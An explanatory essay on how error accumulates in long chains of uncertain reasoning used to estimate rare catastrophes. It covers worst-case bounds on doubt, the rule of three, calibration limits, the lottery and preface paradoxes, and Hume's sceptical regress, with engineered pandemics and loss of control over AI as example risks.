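# Keeping estimates of hard-to-test catastrophic risks calibrated: how error accumulates over long chains of uncertain reasoning, and when it can be bounded

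## Chains of reasoning and the problem of testing estimates of rare catastrophes

A risk estimate gives the probability of some harm over a given period. Analysts can estimate common harms by counting past cases. Insurers, for example, know roughly how many houses burn down each year because thousands do. A catastrophe that has never happened, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen or the loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), has no past cases to count. Analysts instead start from what people have observed, add a mechanism and assumptions about how institutions would respond, and reach a figure several steps later. Such an argument, in which each step relies on the one before it, is called a chain of reasoning. Most of its steps are uncertain and few can be tested, so the final figure may be badly wrong without anyone finding out. The size of the error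 depends on how uncertainty passes from one step to the next, which is partly a mathematical question.

### Basic terms

Probability here means degree of belief, which is how confident someone is that a claim is true, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), which also covers other interpretations, describes the classic way of measuring degrees of belief, by bets. A person whose degree of belief in rain tomorrow is 0.3 regards 30 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Plain belief is too coarse to explain what people do. In *The Logic of Uncertainty*, Edgington (1995) describes two people who both believe there will be no storm at sea. One is virtually certain and takes out his boat, while the other thinks a calm sea only more likely than not and stays ashore.

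The doubt in a claim is one minus its probability, so a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 has a doubt of 0.1 about it. Adams and Levine (1975), who studied how doubt passes from premises to conclusions in deductive arguments, call this quantity "uncertainty".

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B assuming A is true. A fair die has a 1/6 probability of landing on 1, but this rises to 1/3 assuming it lands on an odd number. Two claims are independent when learning whether one is true does not change the probability of the other. The textbook chapter *Conditional probability* gives the example of rolling four or less on a die, which has probability 2/3 and still has probability 2/3 for someone who learns that the number is even, since two of the three even numbers are four or less.

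Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. In Goodwin and Wright's example in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 10% of the days for which she gave a 10% chance of rain. Obeying the laws of probability does not guarantee calibration, because a person can obey them all and still be nearly certain of something absurd. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, an early champion of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, looked for a further standard in people's habits of forming opinions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considered a man who concludes that any yellow toadstool he sees is unwholesome. The best degree of belief for that man is the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome.

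### Multiplying along a chain

The probability that several claims are all true follows from the chain rule, which for three claims reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

The rule extends to any number of claims, and they need not be independent, because each factor already takes the earlier claims into account. Watkins, in *Conditional Probability and Independence*, applies it to drawing three aces in a row from a pack of cards. The factors are 4/52, 3/51 and 2/50, and the product is one in 5,525. Using 4/52 all three times ignores the aces already drawn and gives one in 2,197, about two and a half times too high. With safety equipment, the same mistake can easily make the estimate too low. A flood that disables a plant's main pumps may also reach the backup pumps, and multiplying the two separate failure rates then greatly understates the chance that both fail.

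Suppose an argument has five steps, and an analyst gives each a probability of 0.9, conditional on the steps before it. The probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If each estimate could be off by as much as 0.05, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.44 (with 0.85 at every step) to 0.77 (with 0.95 at every step). Small errors in the individual steps can therefore leave the analyst unable to say whether the whole argument is more likely true than false.

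Those extremes occur only if all five errors are in the same direction. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so a typical error of 0.05 in each step produces a typical error of only about 0.07 in the product. But an analyst who is alarmed by the subject, or tired of other people's alarm, may well err in the same direction at every step, and those errors would not cancel.

The same error changes the result by a much larger factor when the steps are improbable. Five steps, each with a probability of 0.1, give a combined probability of one in 100,000. If each step's estimate may be off by 0.05, the result could be anywhere from about 3 in 10 million to 8 in 100,000, a 243-fold range.

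### Three things called a chain

What the product means depends on what the links are, and writers on risk use the word "chain" for at least three different things.

In one kind of chain, the links are events that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur by a particular route. For example, someone has to make a dangerous pathogen, it has to get out, and it has to spread faster than health authorities can contain it. Multiplying the probability of each event, given the earlier ones, gives the probability of catastrophe by that route, and each further event required lowers it. Overestimating the links makes this figure too high, while overlooking a second route makes the estimate of the total risk too low, however carefully the analyst judged each link in the first.

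In another use, the links are inferences, and the chain ends in a claim about the risk. Suppose an engineer's case that a dam is safe has five steps, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that the whole case holds is then 0.59. The remaining 0.41 is the probability that the case fails somewhere, not the probability that the dam will burst. If the case does fail, the reader has to estimate the risk from whatever else she knows about dams. Lengthening a chain of events therefore lowers the estimated risk, whereas lengthening an argument for safety weakens its assurance and may raise the estimate.

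The doubt in a conclusion also depends on whether the inferences are valid or only probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* contrasts valid arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, with arguments in which they only make it likely, such as inferring from a thousand white swans that all swans are white. If every inference is valid, only the premises contribute doubt, and by the sum-of-doubts rule the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of theirs. Each inference that is only probable adds further doubt.

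The third kind of chain consists of quantities that an analyst multiplies to get an estimate. For example, if 50 laboratories each have one accident per hundred years, and one accident in ten leads to an escape, the estimate is 0.05 escapes a year. Each figure may be too high or too low by some ratio, and these ratios multiply. If all three figures are half their true values, the estimate is too low by a factor of eight. But a figure that is twice its true value exactly offsets one that is half its true value, whereas errors in the premises of an argument seldom cancel.

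Actual estimates tend to mix the three. An analyst may multiply the probabilities of events, defend each probability with an argument, and base some of those arguments on measured rates. This makes it easy to mistake inferences for events. A critic makes this mistake by calling a danger very unlikely because the argument for it has ten steps. The argument's length is a good reason to trust it less, but the danger may exist for reasons that aren't part of the argument.

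### Why rare events defeat calibration

For everyday forecasts, the obvious way to test whether such figures deserve trust is to check their calibration, which is a property of sets of predictions. Forecasters ordinarily become calibrated by noticing that their figures for some set of events were too high or too low and adjusting later figures in similar situations, as *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes. The same paper credits Foster and Vohra (1998) with a mathematical guarantee that, under very mild assumptions, a randomized procedure can keep the calibration error low. But such a procedure works by responding to outcomes, so it needs them to keep arriving.

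A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability forecast was accurate. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on predicting heavy rain, points out that a forecast is strictly right or wrong only if it was 0% or 100%. The system's developers trained it on thirteen years of data and then tested it on all of 2024, but even a full year gave them limited evidence on rain above 5 millimetres an hour, and less on anything heavier.

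If an event has a true rate p per trial, the probability of seeing none in n independent, comparable trials is (1 − p) raised to the power n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Seeing no event in 300 trials is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence, because a process that fails once in a hundred times will produce 300 successes in a row about one time in twenty. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

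For catastrophes, the number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million trials without an event. If we treat years as independent and comparable trials, a hundred years without an event are still consistent with an annual rate of nearly 3%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, considered a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule puts the limit at 1.8%. They then used Bayes' theorem, which combines the data with a prior, meaning what one believed beforehand. Several priors that statisticians commonly consider neutral gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%. A prior based on experience with the older agent, which harmed 1.5 patients in 1,000, gave 0.11%. With no events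 to count, the answer depended mostly on the prior. For a catastrophe without precedent, the prior itself comes from a chain of reasoning.

Erring on the side of caution does not solve the problem, because a figure that is cautious in one step can understate the risk in the next. Smith's newborn daughter was the first to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the "cautious" upper limit on the false-positive rate made her illness look less likely, with a probability of just under 2%, compared with 5.3% using the best estimate of that rate. Combining cautious figures distorts the result even when they all push it in the same direction. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several rule-of-three limits compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5% level.

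Large collections of forecasts are of limited help in testing estimates of rare catastrophes, because the usual scores barely reflect skill on rare events. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who always states the base rate, the usual frequency for that type of question, scores about 0.149. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but still gives 50% on the coin tosses scores 0.125, which is only slightly better. The paper also notes that on questions with low base rates, repeating the base rate can produce better calibration than trying to work out the answer.

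A related problem arises in checking whether an AI model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (2026) argues that the effort this takes grows without bound as the model's errors become rarer. According to the paper, an auditor using a standard test of 14,042 questions can measure calibration no more finely than about 0.028, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. The paper also argues that methods that don't use the correct answers, including a model's evaluation of itself, can in the worst case be wrong about calibration by half the scale or more. Neither people nor models have correct answers against which to check their estimates of unprecedented catastrophes.

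A catastrophe that can happen only once is an even harder case because it offers no comparable trials. One can try to place it in a reference class, a group of similar events with a known frequency, but any event belongs to many such classes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man's chance of living to 80 differs depending on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Goodwin and Wright add that classes drawn from the past usually lack the most extreme events because those are so rare, and that some events, such as the Gulf Stream stopping within twenty years, have no past analogues.

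Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, face the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI's arrival as a one-time event for which no forecast has yet resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on such estimates, though they grant that concrete evidence of an existential risk from AI may come too late and that governments have to set priorities in the meantime.

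### What can stand in for a track record

Even when nobody can check the final estimate, researchers can check parts of the process that produced it. A proof can limit the uncertainty of a conclusion, given the uncertainties of its premises. It needs no data on catastrophes, but it does not show whether someone judged the premises well. Audits of published arguments show how often similar work contained a serious mistake. Experiments in which people or language models estimate chained probabilities with known correct values show whether their errors tend to go in one direction.

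Checking forecasters' records on comparable questions comes closest to a direct test, but those questions may not be similar enough to the ones that matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, precisely worded questions, such as whether a model will pass a given test score by a given date, and poorly calibrated on vague questions about events decades away. It is also unclear whose record should count. The paper finds no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the subject against practised forecasters' skill at forecasting.

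## What logic guarantees: worst-case bounds on a conclusion drawn from uncertain premises

Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the doubt in a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in its premises. This is a worst-case bound because it holds however the premises depend on one another, and an analyst can calculate it using only the doubt in each premise. The bound is close to what most people would have guessed for some arguments, but many times higher for others, because people's confidence in those conclusions comes from an unstated assumption that the premises fail independently.

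### The sum-of-doubts rule

Write u(X) for the doubt in a claim X. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ entail the conclusion C, then:

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Because the premises entail C, C can be false only when at least one premise is false, so the doubt in C is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. For two premises, that probability is u(A₁) + u(A₂) minus the probability that both are false, since the sum counts those cases twice. The doubt in C therefore cannot exceed u(A₁) + u(A₂). Adding premises one at a time extends the result to any number.

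Edgington demonstrates the second step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 long, laid lengthwise inside it. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit. If the lengths are the probabilities of two claims, the overlap is the probability that both are true. The probability that they are not both true is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the separate doubts of 0.1 and 0.2. In her main example, a student reads a notice that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture, then meets Bright hurrying away, and concludes that Dullard will give it. If he is 99% sure of each premise, he must be at least 98% sure of the conclusion.

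The rule applies only when the conclusion cannot be false while all the premises are true. Edgington compares two similar arguments, only one of which meets this condition. Someone who thinks it 90% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than John, and 80% likely that John will get a higher mark than Sue, must think it at least 70% likely that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. The same reasoning fails for tennis matches, because Mary can beat John, and John beat Sue, while Sue beats Mary. Given the same two probabilities, Mary's chance of beating Sue could be anything, including zero.

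The figures must also obey the laws of probability. Edgington derives the rule from the single principle that if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, their probabilities add up to 1. She defends this principle with the example of someone who gives each horse in a three-horse race a 50% chance of winning. That person could reasonably accept a bet on each horse that pays £12 if it wins and costs £10 if it loses. But whichever horse wins, the three bets together gain £12 and lose £20, for a certain loss of £8.

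The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the rule to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who published a proof in 1966. Edgington credits Ernest Adams with first recognising its importance for valid arguments.

### Limits on several claims being true together

The same reasoning gives limits on a conjunction, the claim that several things are all true. For n claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, give both limits:

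max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The lower limit restates the sum-of-doubts rule in probabilities. The upper limit holds because the probability that several claims are all true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one.

If five claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is at least 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 and at most 0.9. If the claims are independent, it is 0.59. Among 100 equally likely situations, each claim is false in ten. In the worst case, no two claims are false in the same situation, so 50 situations contain a false claim and all five claims are true in the other 50. In the best case, all five are false in the same ten situations and true in the other 90.

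If the doubt about each claim stays the same, a common cause of failure makes it more likely that all five claims are true, because it concentrates the failures in fewer situations. Common causes are harmful when one claim is meant to stand in for another that fails, as a plant's backup pump does for its main pump.

These limits apply when people judge each claim's probability separately, as they often do. An analyst who can judge each claim's probability conditional on the earlier ones can use the chain rule instead.

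### How many premises an argument can carry

A premise is essential if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Adams and Levine show, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, that when the premises are consistent and every one is essential, the doubt in the conclusion can equal the sum of the premises' doubts, or 1 if the sum is greater than that, so no proof can guarantee a tighter bound for such an argument.

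If each premise has doubt e, 1/e premises are enough to leave the conclusion with no guaranteed probability above zero. That takes ten premises at a doubt of 0.1 and a hundred at 0.01. The conclusion may well be true even then, but the premises' individual probabilities don't rule out that its probability is zero.

For a short argument of this kind, assuming that the premises are independent raises the guaranteed probability only slightly. With five essential premises, each with a doubt of 0.01, the guaranteed probability is 0.95, and the probability that all five hold is 0.951 if they are independent. With fifty premises the figures are 0.50 and 0.61, and with a hundred they are 0 and 0.37. The sum of the doubts is therefore a good working estimate for a short argument with reliable premises. Engineers use it in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe.

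Weakening a conclusion improves its worst case only if the conclusion no longer needs every premise. Adams and Levine show that any two valid arguments with consistent, essential premises have the same worst case if they have the same number of premises and the same doubts, however strong or weak their conclusions. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people records 629 as Democrats. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats needs every report to be right. If each report has a doubt of 0.02, the doubts add up to 20 and the conclusion's guaranteed probability is zero. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats holds even if 29 of those 629 reports are wrong, so its guaranteed probability is about 0.58.

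### Finding the worst case when premises overlap

The survey has redundancy, meaning that the conclusion still follows if some premises are false, so adding up all the doubts overstates the worst case. Adams and Levine find the actual worst case by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing one sum while keeping others within limits.

The method begins by listing the smallest sets of premises whose joint failure leaves the conclusion unsupported. It assigns each set a probability, the chance that exactly those premises are false. For any given premise, the probabilities of the sets containing it must not add up to more than the probability that the premise is false. The doubt in the conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of all the sets, and the method finds the largest sum that these limits allow.

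The same problem can also be solved by giving each premise a weight, chosen so that the weights in every set on the list add up to at least 1. Multiplying each premise's doubt by its weight and adding the results gives an upper limit on the doubt in the conclusion. This works because, whenever the conclusion is false, all the premises in at least one set are false, so the false premises have a total weight of at least 1. The weighted sum of the doubts equals the average total weight of the false premises, so it is at least as large as the probability that the conclusion is false. The lowest limit that any choice of weights gives (or 1, if that is lower) is exactly the worst case.

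Some conclusions have the form "A and (B or C)". For example, suppose a laboratory keeps a pathogen contained as long as its door seal works and at least one of its two air filters works. The sets to list are the seal alone and the two filters together. If the doubts are 0.05 for the seal, 0.1 for the better filter and 0.2 for the worse one, the best weights are 1, 1 and 0 respectively, and the worst-case doubt is 0.15. The worse filter does not lower this bound, because whatever stops the better filter might always stop the worse one too. If the three parts fail independently, the doubt is only 0.069.

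The weights also show which premise is worth checking. Reducing the doubt in the seal by 0.01 lowers the worst-case bound by 0.01, but improving the less reliable filter doesn't lower the bound until that filter becomes the more reliable one. Adams and Levine caution that checking one premise may change the probabilities of others.

Redundancy can lower the worst-case bound when no single support is stronger than the rest. Suppose the conclusion is that at least two of three claims are true, each with doubt e. It fails only if at least two claims fail, so the sets to list are the three pairs. Giving each claim a weight of one half makes the weights in every pair add up to one. The worst case is therefore 1.5e, which occurs when failures always come in pairs. An argument that relies on a particular two of the claims has a worst case of 2e.

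With many premises, the worst-case doubt can be calculated by counting errors. Suppose 1,000 people in a survey are all reported to be Democrats, each report has a doubt of 0.02, and the conclusion is that more than 900 of them really are. The expected number of wrong reports is 20, but the conclusion fails only if at least 100 are wrong. If the probability of that were above 0.2, the expected number of wrong reports would be above 20, so the worst-case doubt is 0.2. In general, if each of n claims has a doubt of e and more than a of them must be true, the worst-case doubt is e/(1 − a/n), or 1 if that is lower.

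If every premise has doubt e, the worst-case doubt about the conclusion is at least e, however much redundancy the argument has. All the premises might be false in exactly the same situations, in which case a hundred premises would support the conclusion no better than one.

### How much ordinary confidence rests on independence

If three claims each have a 0.1 probability of being false, the conclusion that at least two of them are true has at most a 0.15 probability of being false. If the claims are independent, that probability is 0.028 (0.027 for exactly two false claims plus 0.001 for three). Adams and Levine treat the gap between the worst-case and independent figures as a measure of how far confidence in a conclusion depends on unstated assumptions of independence. They class those assumptions as empirical because they can't be derived from logic.

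The gap is narrow when every premise is essential and can be enormous when the argument is redundant:

| What must be true | Doubt per premise | Worst-case doubt | Doubt if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five of five | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| At least two of three | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.028 |
| At least one of three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| More than 900 of 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Less than one in a trillion trillion trillion |

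Adams and Levine's most striking case concerns claims of identity. Suppose an examiner compares all 45 pairs of ten anonymous letters and finds each time that the same person wrote both. If each finding has a 0.1 probability of being false, the probability that the letters had more than one author can be as high as 0.5. A single letter by someone else would make nine findings false, and the expected number of false findings is 4.5, so the probability of such a letter could be 4.5/9, or 0.5.

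If errors are independent, much weaker evidence can support the conclusion. Adams and Levine suppose that every way of grouping the ten letters by author was equally likely beforehand and that each report is correct only two times in three. The probability that the letters do not all have the same author is then no more than about 0.02. For one letter to have a different author, nine reports must be wrong, and a wrong report is half as likely as a right one, so each such grouping is 512 times less likely than a single author. There are ten such groupings, and together they account for nearly all of the 0.02. Adams and Levine call an inference of this kind "deceptively deductive" because it is valid and its validity seems to justify people's confidence in it, when the justification actually comes from the independence of the errors.

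Some of the worst cases are contrived, but others are realistic. Adams and Levine accept that these cases require extreme dependence, and that people usually imagine premises as separately acquired pieces of information. If every premise is essential, the worst case occurs only when no two premises fail together, which is unusual. But an argument that needs only one of several supports reaches its worst case when they share a weakness, which is common. Two laboratory filters may come from the same faulty batch, and two experts may have read the same mistaken paper. If an argument needs at least two of three claims to be true, and each has a doubt of 0.1, a single weakness shared by all three leaves the conclusion with a doubt of 0.1, more than three times the figure for independent claims.

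An estimate of a rare catastrophe often depends on redundant safeguards. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten and are independent, they all fail together one time in a thousand. With six, the rate is one in a million. If we don't know how they might fail together, logic guarantees only that the rate is at most one in ten in both cases. The very low estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the claim of independence, which needs its own evidence.

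### The lottery and the preface

The lottery paradox shows what happens when people ignore the accumulation of doubt. Suppose a lottery sells a million tickets and exactly one will win. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but together those million beliefs imply that every ticket will lose, which is false. Each belief has a one-in-a-million chance of being false, and these chances add up to 1. Because only one ticket can win, the probability that at least one belief is false equals this sum, which is the worst-case bound.

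*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in his new book. Because readers and reviewers have found mistakes in his earlier books, he also believes, and admits in the preface, that this one contains at least one mistake. These beliefs cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively concludes that each is rational but the set as a whole is not. He acknowledges the unwelcome implication that the author must change his beliefs to have a rational set.

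Edgington traces both paradoxes to treating belief as all or nothing. If a person simply believes each of several claims, it seems she ought to believe all of them together, however many there are. With degrees of belief, she loses little certainty by combining two nearly certain claims, but the loss grows as she combines more. The author then doesn't have to give up any of his claims. Suppose his book makes 999 claims. Together with the admission in the preface, that makes a thousand statements that cannot all be true, so his doubts about them (one minus the probability he gives each) must add up to at least 1. He meets this requirement by giving every statement, including the admission, a probability of 0.999.

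Makinson later came closer to this position. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), he writes that one lesson of the two paradoxes is that combining conclusions is unreliable, though he partly defends the practice as a "lossy" rule.

A long risk assessment is like the author's book in that its writers may have good grounds for every claim and still expect some of the claims to be wrong. How much this matters depends on redundancy. One mistake removes the support for a conclusion that needs every claim, but a conclusion that needs only most of them may survive several.

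### When more premises make the conclusion less precise

Adding detail to an argument can weaken what it guarantees. Wallmann and Kleiter study arguments whose last premise is a conditional probability, such as the probability β that a conclusion H is true if all the earlier premises are. If σ is the lowest possible probability that the earlier premises are all true, then the probability of H lies between βσ and βσ + 1 − σ. This range is 1 − σ wide because nothing is known about H when any of the earlier premises is false.

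One of their examples could describe a disease outbreak. An analyst gives a probability of 0.7 that hospitals will report the first cases quickly, and 0.8 that health authorities will contain the outbreak if they do. The probability of containment is then between 0.56 and 0.86. She decides that vaccine stocks also matter, and gives a probability of 0.8 that they are sufficient and 0.8 that the outbreak will be contained if reporting is quick and stocks are sufficient. Her new range is 0.40 to 0.90, which is wider even though she has taken more into account.

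The range widened because the analyst replaced one of her premises. If she keeps the original conditional probability alongside the new figures, the range returns to 0.56 to 0.86, because adding premises can never widen the range. But the information about the vaccine then has no effect on the result, so she has to choose between this narrower range and a wider one that takes the vaccine into account. Wallmann and Kleiter warn that always choosing the narrowest range leads to overconfidence, though they also think it may often be rational to keep the number of premises small.

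If an analyst keeps adding uncertain premises in this way, the range eventually runs from 0 to 1, once the doubts in the earlier premises add up to 1. Adams and Levine's guarantee also stops constraining the conclusion at that point.

A wider range can still be more informative if it lies elsewhere. Wallmann and Kleiter give a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.1 and update it on two pieces of evidence that hardly distinguish it from its alternative, which puts its probability between about 7% and 8%. Adding a third piece of evidence, with a probability of 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.001 if it is false, moves the range to between 92% and 98%. The new range is several times wider but more useful for deciding what to do. In another of their examples, strong evidence also narrows the range. When every piece of evidence has the same strength, however, each addition widens it.

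Knowing how the premises depend on one another would narrow these ranges. Wallmann and Kleiter point out that assuming independence often reduces the widening, but they consider the assumption strong and often unjustified. They regard exchangeability, under which the order of the events does not affect their joint probability, as more realistic, but it does not stop the ranges from widening.

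## What happens to evidence passed through many uncertain steps

In many long chains of uncertain reasoning, the error stays within a fixed limit, but the conclusion then hardly depends on the evidence at the start. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued mistakenly in 1739 that when people turn reason on their own judgement, every further step adds doubt until they have no grounds for believing anything.

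### Hume's argument that doubt destroys belief

Hume begins *Of scepticism with regard to reason* by arguing that even mathematical results are only probable. The rules of mathematics are certain, but people misapply them, so anyone who works out a sum should also consider how often they have got such sums right. A result becomes more probable each time the mathematician goes over the proof or a colleague agrees with it.

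Hume thinks judgements of probability need the same correction. Someone who considers a claim likely has to allow for his own past mistakes. His estimate of how often he makes mistakes may also be wrong, so he has to allow for that too, and so on without end. According to Hume, each new judgement, even a favourable one, weakens the original belief because the judgement is itself only probable, until "there remain nothing of the original probability".

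Hume thought readers would find no error in this argument and still believe as before, which he took to show that belief is closer to feeling than to reasoning. He writes that after the first couple of doubts, the thinking becomes forced and unnatural, and further doubts have little effect.

### The missing half of the calculation

*Till at last there remain nothing* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2020) illustrates the argument with Maurice, a mathematician who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. A is the claim that this answer is right, and B is the claim that he is justified in trusting his arithmetic, as he does. He isn't certain of B either, so he considers how likely his judgement about B is to be sound, and so on.

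Most earlier writers who put Hume's argument into mathematical form multiplied these probabilities together. An infinite product of numbers below 1 usually falls to zero, which seems to be Hume's result. Some of these writers, including the philosophers Charles Sanders Peirce and W. V. Quine, objected that the product can stay above zero if its factors approach 1 fast enough.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg think this objection misses the real mistake, which is to multiply at all. Maurice's answer may be right even if his trust in his arithmetic is misplaced, for example because two slips cancelled out. The rule of total probability covers both cases:

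P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

P(A) is therefore a weighted average of the probability that the answer is right if B is true and the probability that it is right if B is false. P(A) cannot fall below the lower of these two probabilities, however much Maurice doubts B.

In Atkinson and Peijnenburg's first illustration, each judgement has a probability of 0.9 if the next one up is true and 0.5 if it is false. If Maurice is certain of B, his answer has a probability of 0.9. Adding further doubts lowers this to 0.86, then 0.844, and eventually towards five-sixths, or about 0.833. In their second illustration, the two figures are 0.8 and 0.3, and Maurice starts by giving B a probability of 0.5. The probability of his answer then rises with each further doubt, from 0.55 to 0.575 and eventually towards 0.6. In both cases, the change made by each new doubt shrinks towards zero.

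Other well-known philosophers also left out the second half of the calculation. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) describe in *Fading Foundations* how C. I. Lewis argued in 1929 that every probable belief must rest on something certain, because the probabilities in an endless chain of merely probable reasons would multiply to zero. Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in 1948 and admitted the error when the philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed it out. Lewis still doubted in 1952 that anyone could prove that the probability from such a chain settles above zero.

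### Whether reason requires endless doubt

Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, objects to an earlier step, the claim that reason obliges people to keep doubting. He imagines having to solve a quadratic equation when a wrong answer will cost him $1,000. If he is worried about his answer, he should check his working. His past record becomes useful if someone offers to insure him against a mistake. If he has solved 95% of such equations correctly, he should be willing to pay $50 for the insurance.

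Hume would then have him assess how good he is at assessing his own record. Millican replies that if he doubts the 95% figure, he should count again. Assessing his own assessments would help only if he had evidence about them, for instance that they had always been three percentage points too high. He could then lower his figure to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance, but he would still give the same answer to the equation. If he went on to ask how well he assesses his assessments, he would almost certainly have no data, and his speculations would not count as evidence.

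Millican also repeats the philosopher Thomas Reid's 1785 objection that if someone checks a judgement and the check comes out well, he should become more confident in it, not less. Hume wanted people to judge their reasoning by its record, so they should judge the habit of endless self-doubt the same way. Millican expects that habit to do badly, because people reason less reliably as their thinking becomes more abstract.

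These two replies to Hume are compatible. One shows that the doubts would not destroy a belief even if someone pursued them forever, and the other shows that there is rarely any reason to pursue them far. However, Millican's reply is less reassuring for people who estimate the risk of unprecedented catastrophes. His example works because someone has marked his earlier equations, but those people have no such record of their past accuracy, even for that first question.

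### How probability changes along a chain

The calculation that rescues Maurice's belief applies to any chain in which each claim supports the next. Suppose each claim has probability a if the claim before it is true, and a lower probability b if the claim before it is false. If the earlier claim has probability p, the probability of the next one is:

p′ = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

As an illustration, let a be 0.9 and b be 0.2. If the first claim is certainly true, the next three have probabilities of 0.9, 0.83 and 0.781. If it is certainly false, they have probabilities of 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438. The two sequences are approaching the same value, which is the probability that a further step would leave unchanged. Setting p′ equal to p and solving gives:

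p* = b / (1 − a + b)

With these figures p* is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.667. Subtracting p* from both sides of the rule for p′ shows how quickly the probabilities approach it:

p′ − p* = (a − b)(p − p*)

Each step multiplies the distance from the limit by a − b, which here is 0.7, so after n steps the distance is (a − b)ⁿ times its starting value. After ten steps that factor is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so changing the first claim from certainly false to certainly true moves the conclusion's probability by less than 0.03.

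| Steps | First claim true | First claim false | Difference | 0.9 multiplied by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.830 | 0.340 | 0.490 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 0.723 | 0.555 | 0.168 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.028 | 0.349 |
| 20 | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.001 | 0.122 |

The last column gives the probability that every claim in the chain is true, assuming the first one is. After ten steps, this is about half the probability that the conclusion is true, because the conclusion is often true even when an earlier claim is false.

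Atkinson and Peijnenburg call the declining influence of the first claim "fading foundations". In their example, a bacterium has some trait with probability 0.99 if her mother had it and 0.04 if her mother lacked it. Over many generations, the probability of the trait approaches 0.8, whatever it was for the first ancestor. These links are much stronger than those in the table above, so the first ancestor's influence fades slowly. If she had the trait with probability 0.7, a descendant with ten generations in between has it with probability 0.743. If she had it with probability 0.95, the descendant's probability is 0.885. With a hundred generations in between, the two figures are 0.799 and 0.801.

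The limit depends only on the probability that a true claim leads to a false one, 1 − a, and the probability that a false claim leads to a true one, b. The odds on the conclusion settle at b to 1 − a, which in the first example is 0.2 to 0.1, or 2 to 1. If the two kinds of error are equally likely, the limit is 0.5, which represents no opinion either way. This is close to what Hume predicted if, as Millican argues, he measured probability on a scale where zero means indifference rather than certain falsehood.

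If b is zero, the limit is zero, and multiplying along the chain is correct. Millican's example is an accumulator bet, which pays only if all of its predictions come true. The chance of winning falls towards zero as the gambler adds predictions. A chain of events leading to a catastrophe by one particular route works the same way. In an argument that a catastrophe is likely, however, b is rarely zero, because the danger may be real even if the argument fails. Analysts who give a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones hold, have estimated a but not b.

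### Chains in which the start does not fade

If a is 1 and b is 0 at every step, each claim is true exactly when the one before it is, so every claim in the chain has the same probability as the first.

The start of an endless chain can also keep some influence when every link is imperfect, provided the links differ and nearly all of them are extremely reliable. The remaining influence is the product of a − b over all the links, and the loss at each link is 1 − (a − b). The product stays above zero if the losses add up to a finite total, but if they add up to infinity, it falls to zero and the start loses all influence.

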